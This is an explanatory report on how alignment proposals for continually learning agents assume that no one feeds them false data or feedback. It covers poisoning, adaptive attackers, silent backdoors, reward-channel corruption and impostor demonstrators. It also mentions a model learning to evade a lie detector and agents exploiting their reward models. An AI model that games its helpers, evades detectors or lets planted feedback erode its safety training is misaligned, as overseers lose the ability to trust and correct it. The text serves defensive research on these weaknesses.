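# Benign-environment assumptions in alignment proposals for continually learning agents

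## What continually learning agents are and what a benign environment is

A continually learning agent is an AI agent that keeps changing after its release in response to what it encounters in use. The change may be to its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network) or to its memory, skills or tools. Most language models have not worked this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as linear. Developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, then repeat these steps for a later version. The model does not learn from people while they use it. Continual learning removes this separation between training and use, so the agent also learns from the people and documents it works with.

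Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed many ways to keep a learning agent safe. The arguments for these proposals often assume, explicitly or not, that the environment is benign, meaning that no one who supplies the agent's data, feedback or surroundings is trying to mislead it. This assumption can be reasonable for a household robot that learns from its owner, but it is much less reasonable for a public assistant that learns from a million strangers, because some of them benefit if it learns the wrong thing.

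### The learning loop

An agent that books travel suggests a hotel, and the user turns it down. Software records the refusal as a low score, which reaches the learning rule through a path called the reward channel. The learning rule turns the score into an update, perhaps one that makes similar suggestions less likely. The update is stored either in the agent's weights or in a text note that this user avoids hostels. Before the change takes effect, it should pass an update check, which is a set of tests on the changed agent. Then the user sees a new suggestion and the loop starts again. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, reports that a full cycle there takes about five hours.

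Some loops do not change the underlying model. *LiSA* (2026) keeps the base of a guardrail (a filter that screens what an agent does) fixed and organises occasional user reports into reusable structure around it, because failures are rare and repeated retraining is often impractical. *AutoSpec* (2026) starts from expert-written safety rules and revises them using the labels users and reviewers produce when they approve or reject an agent's borderline actions. Both designs update the safeguard itself, so dishonest feedback could make it worse at catching dishonesty.

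### Weights, text and the size of a change

If someone plants harmful content in an update, it matters a great deal where the update is stored. If an agent retrieves a harmful document, its operator can delete the document. If the same content has shaped the weights, nobody knows how to remove it reliably, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. Nothing separates the weights that carry safety training from the rest, either, and neural networks tend to overwrite old learning with new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

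As one response, *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language model systems, recommends first putting new information into retrieval or memory, watching how the system uses it, and moving only stable patterns into the weights. It also recommends running regression tests, which check that old behaviour survives, around each such move. This gives someone time to notice a bad entry, but a false entry that an attacker repeats for months will also look stable.

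*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues from June 2026, draws two further distinctions. Updates are unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested before release, and bounded if something limits the drift. Updates are legible if a person can read what the agent learned, and inscrutable if not. Both distinctions are matters of degree. Text tends to be legible and weights tend not to be, though researchers may find ways to interpret weight changes. One drawback of text is that if everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, someone can copy that learning into another agent without stealing any weights.

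Limiting the size of an agent's updates does not necessarily limit the harm they can do. For example, changing the account number to which an agent sends payments may alter only one line in its memory file, but it could send the money to the wrong account.

### Four kinds of bad data

Bad data reaches a learner in several forms, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

- Random noise consists of errors that do not depend on what would harm the learner most. A passenger on a bumpy bus taps thumbs-down by accident.
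- Systematic corruption is a steady gap between the signal the learner sees and the true one, whether or not anyone intends it. A rating form records five stars whenever somebody closes it unanswered.
- Strategic misreporting comes from a person who has a real preference and exaggerates it to pull the model their way. Someone who slightly prefers short answers gives every long one the lowest mark.
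- An adaptive attacker fits false data to the learner and revises it as the learner changes. A hotel owner plants reviews for the travel agent to read, looks at the next day's recommendations and rewrites the reviews that failed.

Suppose a learner judges an answer by the mean of *n* ratings between 0 and 1. Honest ratings have a mean of 0.4, which is the correct value, and a standard deviation of 0.3. If all the ratings are honest, the typical error of the estimate is 0.3/√*n*, or about 0.0095 for 1,000 ratings and 0.00095 for 100,000. Now suppose attackers supply 5% of the ratings, all of them 1. The expected mean becomes 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43. As long as the attackers keep their share, this error of 0.03 remains however many ratings arrive, and the learner becomes more confident in the wrong value.

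A proof that a learner finds the right answer given enough noisy data doesn't guarantee that it will do so when false data grows as fast as the honest data. An attacker who adapts will also concentrate false data where honest data is scarce. Fifty false ratings have little effect among a million, but they outnumber the honest ratings on a question that only twenty honest people have rated.

Poisoning means planting data, ratings or experience so that the learner later behaves as the attacker wishes. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) names another way a safe agent can go wrong, which is accidentally unlearning its safety training. The Oxford initiative sketches how this might happen. Users push back when a coding assistant refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction picks up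 the pattern and refuses less. Even though the users are honest, their feedback is systematically wrong as a guide to safety because it measures satisfaction. An attacker could exploit this just by imitating an annoyed professional.

The sketch is hypothetical, and some evidence suggests that ordinary drift is milder. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness alone kept 84% of their safety gains. This is reassuring about training without an attacker, but the paper also cites earlier work in which a small number of adversarial examples was enough to bypass safety training.

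### What an attacker model has to specify

An attacker here is a person or program that shapes what the agent learns towards a goal that the agent's developers and honest users do not share. A claim that an agent resists attack means little until someone states the attacker's goal, access point, budget and ability to adapt.

The hotel owner wants more bookings, a goal that is narrower than wrecking the agent and probably harder to spot. Another attacker might want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The owner can influence the agent only through public reviews, not through the reward channel or the training code. Access can also be indirect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent trained on its own deployment logs may learn from malicious web content and attempts to bypass its safeguards. Whoever wrote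 that content may have wanted only to fool the agent once, and may not have known that it learns.

Mathematical guarantees usually limit the attacker's corruption budget, the total amount of false data the attacker may introduce. The attacker's computing power also matters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked language models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters by appending short strings to their inputs. Success rose smoothly with the computing power used for the attack, both for undefended models and for models whose training had included attacks. These were attacks on inputs, so the figures do not transfer to poisoning. But for poisoning too, a low success rate for an attack that uses little computing power is weak evidence about one that uses much more.

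How well an attacker can adapt depends on what it can observe. Some attackers must commit all their false data in advance, while others see each response and adjust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes levels of attacker knowledge that range from a general idea of how the target works, to the ability to query it, to full access to its weights and code. The essay advises against relying on secrecy, because human researchers have often carried out successful attacks without inside access.

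### Six assumptions, and how to find a hidden one

Six benign-environment assumptions recur in proposals for learning agents. Each concerns a particular part of the learning loop, and a single deceptive input in the right place can be enough to make the assumption false.

| Assumption | Where it enters | A lie that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| An honest teacher | Value learning: the agent infers what people want from their actions, choices or statements | A person stages choices for the agent to see |
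| An intact channel | The reward channel | Someone alters the score on its way to the learning rule |
| Attackers diluted by honest users | Preference tuning: updates make a language model's higher-rated responses more likely | A small group aims its ratings where few others vote |
| Recoverable mistakes with a sound adviser | Exploration, when the agent tries unfamiliar actions | The adviser vouches for a trap, a state that does lasting harm and that the agent cannot leave |
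| Trustworthy experience | Memory and self-improvement | A web page or another agent leaves a false record |
| Checks that reveal harm | The update check | A backdoor stays silent during the tests |

Authors seldom state the assumption that nobody lies. More often, a technical assumption implies it. For example, a proof that assumes the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution excludes an attacker who reacts to the learner, and a model of human behaviour in which people choose better options more often than worse ones excludes a person who chooses badly on purpose.

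A practical way to find a benign-environment assumption is to write the safety argument out as steps, list everyone who supplies anything to the agent, and check which step fails first if one of them lies. For a design like the one in *AutoSpec*, the argument might be that reviewers label actions as safe or unsafe, the labels show where the existing rules are wrong, and the revised rules are therefore safer. Suppose one reviewer deliberately approves dangerous deletions. If the revision step trusts each label, the second step fails, which shows that the design assumed honest reviewers. Its developers might then require several reviewers to agree. The argument now holds with one dishonest reviewer, but it assumes that attackers are a minority among those who vote on any given rule. Repairs often replace one assumption with another, ideally a weaker one, so it is worth checking what the new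 assumption requires.

### The 2023 argument about exploitable helpers

The FAR.AI essay, published in March 2023, examined what happens to alignment proposals if the AI systems they rely on are easy to fool. It argued that most proposals use helper systems to train or check a main system that will act in the world. A helper might be a reward model, which scores the main system's answers by predicting how people would rate them. The essay's best guess was that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit every contemporary machine learning system doing a non-trivial task. If training rewards the main system for getting high scores from a helper, then exploiting the helper's weaknesses earns as much reward as doing the job properly, and is often easier.

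Great skill did not seem to protect a system from exploitation. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program for the board game Go, with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. The essay then gave five families of proposals subjective ratings for how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit its helper.

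| Alignment proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI assistance for human judges) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (copying demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (a model consults copies of itself, and a new model learns from the result) | High | Low | Medium |
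| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Much depends on what training gives the agent an incentive to do. Training maximises the signal from a reward model, whereas imitation only requires a match with the demonstrations. An auditing tool supplies no training signal in principle, but in practice it puts some pressure on training, because a developer whose expensive model fails an audit will probably adjust the training and try again. If developers check an agent after every update, this cycle repeats constantly.

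The "attacker" can be a simple optimisation process that happens to find the helper's errors and reinforces whatever exploits them, without any malicious person involved, so a benign environment requires more than well-meaning people. According to the essay, an overseer that keeps learning can correct itself after being fooled, but learning online also gives the attacker influence over its training data. The authors conceded that many of the individual dangers were already familiar and that systems might tolerate many low-stakes errors. They estimated a 35% chance that robustness to attack would never be solved.

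FAR.AI's later findings are more mixed. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) restated the central worry as a "student" model exploiting its "teacher". Howe and colleagues found that attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computing power, at every model size they studied, but that this advantage shrank as models grew and might eventually reverse. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave found that using a lie detector in training could lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the set-up. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's head, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that he had expected attackers to win for years, but that the evidence now pointed to defenders winning on one problem, stopping language models from giving detailed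 help with harmful requests.

That change of mind makes the blanket pessimism of 2023 look overstated, but it leaves most questions about learning loops open. A safeguard against harmful requests can be strong when its makers control what it learns from, and none of these later results concerns a helper whose training data an attacker can reach.

### Who chooses the training data after release

The 2023 essay mostly concerned training that developers ran themselves. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the 2026 series by Subramani and colleagues, starts from the loss of that control. Before release, a company can pick its training environments, remove those that reward bad conduct, and mix in enough material on good conduct. A strong continual learner might do most of its learning after release, in whatever jobs people give it. Its training objective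 would then be success at those jobs, which nobody selected with alignment in mind.

The post compares these agents to people at work. Staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding the obvious signs of AI writing. These analogies and one example are weak evidence for a forecast of how far agents will drift, but they do show that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a workplace even if no one lies to it.

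An attacker can exploit the loss of control. When a customer uploads a dataset to adjust a model, the provider can examine the whole set before training begins. But a malicious user can show a continually learning agent the same material one item at a time, which makes it much harder to detect. Filtering the original training data also helps less, because the agent can encounter the removed material later. More generally, safety work done before release no longer settles how the agent will behave. Chan makes a similar argument about methods built for static models in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* Legible updates help somewhat, because a filter can then inspect what the agent kept as well as what it was shown.

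According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents with unbounded and opaque updates. The post predicts that developers of open models will do so once the techniques spread, and competition could then lead others to follow. A company might instead keep such an agent in-house and release tested snapshots, which lets the company choose the data again but stops the released copy from learning on the job. Or it might give the agent a little training in its intended character every day before putting it back to work. The company would then supply some of the data while the rest still came from outside, so its portion would have to be strong enough to outweigh whatever an attacker adds.

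## Value learning assumes an honest teacher

In value learning, an agent infers what people want instead of starting with a fixed objective. A common method is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a person's behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning can infer that the owner wants coffee. To do this, the robot must assume something about how people's actions relate to their wants, and the usual assumptions only cover people who are sincere.

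### A game with one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to align a robot. A robot that copies the reward function of a person who wants coffee might try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if alone, but someone who wants the robot to learn would slow down and show it where the spare coffee is. The paper proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning instead, a game that later papers often call an assistance game.

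The game has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, the two actions and θ. A solution is a pair of strategies that maximizes the expected total reward. The paper proves that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ. It can therefore discard the record of who showed it what, but it would need that record if one of its teachers turned out to be dishonest.

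Because both players receive the same reward, the human gains nothing by lying. If she wants θ but acts as if she wants something else, the robot pursues the wrong goal and her own reward suffers, because it still depends on θ. Even a person with an ugly goal has no reason to hide it, since the robot's task is to help with whatever θ is. Deceit is useful only when the robot should serve one person but gets its evidence from another. That other person has a separate reward, which the definition doesn't include.

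A person who shares a reward with a robot may still act in ways that misrepresent what she wants. In an example from the paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, the robot infers a strong preference and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. Both she and the robot do better when she hides her slight preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect users to break the robot's assumptions to teach it. An outsider could steer the robot's belief in the same way without sharing the payoff that makes this harmless.

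### How much one demonstration can count

To learn from a person's action, the robot needs the probability that she would take it under each possible goal. The usual formula makes this probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect after taking the action, given her goal, and β measures how reliably she picks good actions. At β = 0 she acts at random, and at a very high β she almost always chooses the best action.

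In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used this formula as one way to drop the game's original assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Their method works for any human whose choices follow a known pattern based on her own Q-values. This includes a cook who sometimes reaches for the tomatoes when she wants a sandwich, but not a liar, because a liar's choices depend on the goal she is pretending to have.

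Suppose there are two actions and two possible goals. The first action is better by an amount D under the first goal, and the second action is better by D under the second goal. Seeing a person take the first action multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by exp(β × D), which has no upper limit. This is sensible for honest people, who seldom make mistakes when a lot is at stake, so their high-stakes choices are strong evidence of what they want. But a liar doesn't care about the loss that makes the choice look like strong evidence.

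For example, a robot that tidies an office might start with two equally likely hypotheses, that the owner wants old papers kept, which is true, or that the owner wants them destroyed. The robot sees the owner file an old receipt six times, and each time the evidence favours the true hypothesis by 9 to 1. Together, these demonstrations favour it by 9⁶, or 531,441 to 1. Then somebody else shreds a folder of signed contracts. So much appears to depend on this choice that it favours the false hypothesis by 1,000,000 to 1, which leaves that hypothesis ahead by about 1.9 to 1. Because the weight of a demonstration grows exponentially with its apparent stakes, the stakes only have to be about 6.3 times as high as they were for a receipt.

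The robot's designer could instead assume that any demonstration has a 10% chance of being arbitrary, with both actions equally likely. The probability of each action becomes 0.9 times its old value, plus 0.05. The probabilities of an honest filing under the two hypotheses change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.86 and 0.14, a ratio of 6.14 to 1. The probabilities of the shredding change from nearly 1 and 0 to about 0.95 and 0.05, so the shredding can't shift the odds by more than 19 to 1, however high the stakes.

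| Evidence | Usual likelihood | With 10% arbitrary demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| One honest demonstration | 9 to 1 for the truth | 6.14 to 1 for the truth |
| Six honest demonstrations | 531,441 to 1 for the truth | About 53,700 to 1 for the truth |
| One false demonstration | 1,000,000 to 1 for the lie | At most 19 to 1 for the lie |
| All seven together | About 1.9 to 1 for the lie | About 2,800 to 1 for the truth |

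This small change is a large improvement, but it also limits honest demonstrations. If the owner really did want some contracts destroyed, her own demonstration would count for at most 19 to 1, and she would need five of them to reach the weight that one had before. A liar can also get around the limit by repeating the false demonstration. Four false demonstrations count for 19⁴, or 130,321 to 1, which is more than the six honest ones. If the agent keeps learning for months, a patient liar has plenty of chances to supply four.

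The same weakness appears outside value learning. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) studies a method that searches for a system's best settings by trying them out. Earlier defences assumed a limit on the total amount of corruption, so one large enough false result could defeat them. The paper's algorithm assumes a limit only on how often results are false, and each false result can be arbitrarily extreme. A limit on frequency seems right for demonstrations too, since shredding one folder is a single act however much it seems to reveal.

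### Reading people as acting or as teaching

People may behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a robot should assume that they do. A literal human pursues her goal, while a pedagogic human chooses actions that will inform a literal robot, which is one that expects people to be literal. A pedagogic robot expects people to be teaching.

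For example, a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass might see a person take the pavement. A literal human who is allowed on the grass takes either route equally often, so a literal robot that starts with even odds would put the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. A pedagogic human who is allowed on the grass would walk across it to make this clear, so a pedagogic robot concludes that grass is forbidden. If the person was acting literally, the pedagogic robot is overconfident, because there is still a one in three chance that grass is allowed.

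Milli and Dragan proved that this holds in general for games with a shared payoff. From best to worst, the pairs rank as follows:

1. Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. Pedagogic human, literal robot
3. Literal human, literal robot
4. Literal human, pedagogic robot

The proof compares each pair in the ranking with the next, and neighbouring pairs may tie. When the human is pedagogic, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as any other because it is the best response to her. When the robot is literal, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal one because, by definition, she improves on literal behaviour. When the human is literal, the literal robot is the best response. So if a robot must misjudge people, it should err by taking them literally.

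The proof's step about teaching assumes that the person is sincere. A person who wants the robot to fail won't pick the response that improves the shared payoff, so the ranking doesn't apply to her. Still, the grass example suggests that a pedagogic robot would be easier to mislead. A prankster could teach it a false rule just by staying on the pavement, which is too ordinary to attract notice.

Milli and Dragan also tested the theorem on human data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 online participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The rest knew that a learner would see their route, and they also earned the learner's points as a bonus. The robots then had to guess the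 reward function from the routes.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with those who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did better than the pedagogic robot with the people who were teaching, although that difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model fitted only 70% of the participants who were supposed to teach, whereas the literal model fitted 89.7% of those who were only playing. Simulating such a mixed group cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten points, to 90%, and hardly affected the literal robot. At 90% the pedagogic robot should still have been ahead, so people must also depart from the model in other ways.

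Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend robots that expect to be taught. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At the decisive move, placing a block on the side suits both shapes, while placing it on top suits only one. If a literal robot starts by giving the shape that needs the side block less than one-third probability, seeing the person place that block can't raise the probability above one half, however rational the robot takes the person to be, so it builds the wrong shape. A robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top. If the person is fully rational, this one action makes the robot certain of the intended shape, whatever it believed before.

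They call this robot corrigible, meaning that its user can correct it, and they respond to the criticism that it is fragile by pointing out that a more responsive robot gives people more control. This argument is good when only the user can place blocks. If a stranger can place one, the stranger gets the same control, and the robot could go from 99% confidence in the right shape to near certainty in the wrong one. If its belief reaches exactly 1, no later evidence can change it. The results are mathematical and simulated, so they don't settle what happened with Milli and Dragan's participants.

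*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) includes an experiment with an "adversarial" teacher, which might seem to fill the gap. The paper's learner takes account of why its teacher chose a particular example. In each round the teacher sees a small batch of correctly labelled examples, typically 20, and picks the one that will help most. It learns from both the chosen example and the ones the teacher passed over. With a helpful teacher, this learner improved much faster than an ordinary one, and it also did better in a small study with 20 students as teachers.

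In the adversarial test, the teacher picked the least helpful example instead. The ordinary learner barely improved, while the teacher-aware learner still learned well. But this teacher only withheld useful examples and never sent false data, and the experimenters had set the learner in advance to expect an unhelpful teacher. When they paired a learner that expected help with a teacher who chose at random, modeling the teacher brought no benefit, probably because the learner treated random choices as informative. Knowing a teacher's intentions is clearly useful, but a learner in public use would first have to find them out.

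### Who counts as the human

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game has one human, and the robot knows who that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention an extension to several people with competing objectives, but leave it to later work. Outside the game, an agent can observe many people, such as a guest who turns down the heating or a stranger who emails an office assistant. The guest is honest, but her action is evidence of what she wants, and a robot that attributes it to the owner will learn something false about the owner's preferences.

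An impostor goes further and acts as the owner would if the owner wanted something else. Suppose the tidying robot can recognise people and is 99% sure that each demonstration comes from the owner. If the other 1% of demonstrations are arbitrary, the limit on how far a single demonstration can shift the odds rises from 19 to 1 to 199 to 1. Better identification lets the owner's most important demonstrations count for more, so it is useful even if it sometimes fails.

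A persistent impostor is harder to deal with, because the demonstrations are no longer independent. Suppose the robot gives a 10% chance that every demonstration it has seen came from one impostor, who perfectly imitates an owner who wants papers destroyed. The demonstrations are then at least a tenth as likely if the real owner wants the papers kept as if she wants them destroyed. If the robot starts from even odds, its odds that she wants them destroyed can never exceed 10 to 1, even after a million demonstrations from an honest owner who does want this.

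Observing more behaviour can't resolve that doubt, because the impostor behaves as the owner would. The robot needs another kind of evidence, such as a password, a recognised face or a confirmation sent to the owner's phone. We must then assume that nobody has stolen the password or the phone. That is usually easier to check than whether everyone in view is sincere, but neither the definition of the game nor the usual likelihood includes such a check.

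### Caution and richer models of people

Defenders of value learning can reasonably reply that an agent unsure what people want has an incentive to ask questions, hold back from drastic actions and accept correction. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that training on human ratings, by contrast, discourages a model from asking for clarification because it aims for a highly rated answer straight away. They built a Minecraft assistant that helps a person build a house without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the person has. With a simulated human, the assistant cut the human's actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house built from 70.8% to 79.8%.

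The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it removed the rest. It would presumably do the same for a stranger who broke that block. Laidlaw and colleagues note that assistance games remove the assistant's incentives to deceive, because its success depends on the human's true reward and not on human approval. This claim does not cover deception by the human, who in their game still shares that reward.

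Caution helps somewhat in the office example. After a single lie, the robot is only about 65% confident that the owner wants papers destroyed, so it might well stop and ask. But a second lie like the first would raise the odds to nearly 1.9 million to 1, and the robot would see no reason to ask. False evidence removes uncertainty just as quickly as true evidence. Asking also helps only if the robot asks the owner, and the person standing at the shredder may be someone else.

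A robot's response to very strange behaviour could provide a further safeguard. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out actions that would be unlikely under every goal, because a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This could stop a clumsy attacker, but a competent one would act exactly as a person with the false goal would, giving the robot no reason to hesitate.

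The other part of the reply is that designers can add liars to the robot's model of people. Suppose the tidying robot assigns a 10% chance that any demonstration comes from someone who always tries to make it destroy papers. Shredding then counts for at most 10 to 1, while filing a receipt still counts for the full 9 to 1, because this liar never files anything. The robot now favours the truth by about 53,000 to 1, compared with 2,800 to 1 when it expected arbitrary behaviour. But if the attacker wants the robot to keep papers that the owner needs destroyed, this model offers no protection, and a single high-stakes filing can again have unlimited weight. Caution helps only against lies the robot considers possible. Assuming arbitrary behaviour protects against lies in both directions, at some loss of accuracy.

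Making the model more realistic may not help either. Milli and Dragan gave their pedagogic robot a mixed model that predicted people's behaviour much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. They also proved that a better predictor can be worse at inferring goals. In their example, the better predictor does better on an observation that already identifies the goal and worse on the ambiguous one, where the robot needs help. A model of liars could have the same fault if it predicted most people's behaviour well but was poor at telling an honest person from a convincing fraud.

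### Adversaries in newer work

Some recent theory includes an adversary, though not in the teacher's role. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a human and an assistant who learn to coordinate over many rounds. The human's preference may change from round to round, which suits a continually learning agent better than a single fixed θ. The paper's algorithms have guarantees on regret, defined as the gap between the reward the two collect and about 63% of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies. The benchmark is set at 63% because the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty.

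The guarantees require that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, in one small game there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and the pair scores a point when the assistant guesses the preference. With hindsight, a fixed code for the two most common preferences is right at least two-thirds of the time. But the human and the assistant choose their strategies separately, so the adversary can always find a preference that they get right at most half the time. On average, they score at least a sixth of a point per round less than the fixed code, even though the human is sincere and shares the assistant's reward. The guarantees also require that the reward the assistant sees after each round is accurate.

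Research on inverse reinforcement learning often uses the word "robust" for problems other than dishonest teaching. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) deals with data that several reward functions could explain equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) deals with demonstrators who behave suboptimally. Both problems arise even when the demonstrators are honest, and a method that copes with clumsy demonstrations may do badly when someone skilfully demonstrates the wrong goal.

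Deliberate deception appears more often in work on privacy, where the person being watched needs protection. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a radar system could hide its strategy from a hostile observer by choosing responses slightly worse for itself. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) describes a way to mislead an observer without tailoring the behaviour to the observer's method of inference. In value learning, the robot is the observer, and it is the one that needs protection. These results suggest that an attacker may not need to know exactly how a robot learns, which supports FAR.AI's advice against relying on secrecy.

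An attacker's power is simpler to specify when the agent learns from labels. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the learner receives one binary label for each course of behaviour it carries out. An attacker sees each true label and can reverse up to C of them, and the learner knows this limit. This attacker is strong, but it can only reverse labels, whereas a false demonstrator can also choose the situation in which a lie has the most effect. A household robot would need a limit on both kinds of attacker, and its owner would have to guess how many of the people it meets are lying.

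## Reward learning and safe exploration assume an intact channel and a sound adviser

Instead of having an agent infer what people want from their behaviour, its designers can give it a score, called the reward, and let it learn by trial and error which actions earn the most. The agent then doesn't need a sincere demonstrator, but the reward it observes has to match the one its designers meant. Because it learns by trying things, it must also be able to recover from its mistakes or have someone trustworthy to ask before it acts.

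### Rewards that are wrong in some states

Theorists usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in them, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added a corruption function, which maps a state and its true reward to the reward the agent observes there. In this corrupt-reward decision process, the agent learns from observed rewards, but its regret is calculated only from true rewards.

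In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot then observes a reward of 1 there, whatever the true reward is. Because the corruption is systematic, returning to the shower doesn't reveal the true reward. The same model applies when a person secretly raises the observed reward in certain states.

The model does restrict an attacker in one way, by keeping the error in each state fixed. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens if the agent's actions can influence the corruption, or if the agent is wrong about which state it is in. An attacker who watches the agent and adapts might exploit either possibility.

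### Mirror-image worlds

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0.2 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. In world A, both observations are correct. In world B, the kitchen is really worth 0.8 and the shower 0, so the sensor is wrong about both. The robot sees the same numbers in either world, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share *p* of its time in the shower, its average true reward is 0.2 + 0.8*p* in A and 0.8 − 0.8*p* in B. The best possible averages are 1 and 0.8, so the robot loses 0.8(1 − *p*) in A and 0.8*p* in B. These losses add up to 0.8 whatever *p* is, so the robot loses at least 0.4 in one of the two worlds.

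Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example to problems where any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any world and build its mirror image by replacing each true reward *r* with 1 − *r*. Choose the mirror world's corruption function so that the agent observes for 1 − *r* exactly what it observed for *r* in the original.
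2. The agent now sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Over *t* steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*.
3. The best policy in the mirror world is the worst policy in the original. The agent's regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies in the original.
4. At least one of these regrets is half the gap or more. Starting from the world with the largest gap, we find that every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

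More data or computing power can't improve on this, because no observation can distinguish a world from its mirror image. The designers have to rule out some worlds in advance.

### A limit on the number of corrupt states

All the positive results in Everitt and colleagues' paper assume that the designers make sure certain states are safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most *q* of the other states are corrupt. Limiting the size of each error instead would exclude all of the paper's examples, where a state with little or no true reward can appear highly rewarding.

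Two natural agent designs can still fail under this assumption. Both are Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each possible world and update these probabilities as they learn. One maximises the reward it observes. The other treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. Everitt and colleagues made the task easy by letting the agent reach every state and stay there, and by making at least half of the risky states worth 0.5 or more. Yet on some problems both agents lose 1 − 1/*n* per step in the long run, where *n* is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, they lose 0.99 out of a possible 1.

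The second agent does this badly even though it doesn't value false rewards. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that seems best. But in another world with identical observations, that state is worth only 1/*n* and the state with the lowest observed reward is worth 1. This requires only two corrupt states. The agent never finds out which world it is in, because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state.

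### Judging a state from somewhere else

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask someone whether showering is useful. Their smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. The pair (0, 1) means state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1.

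| Feedback | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
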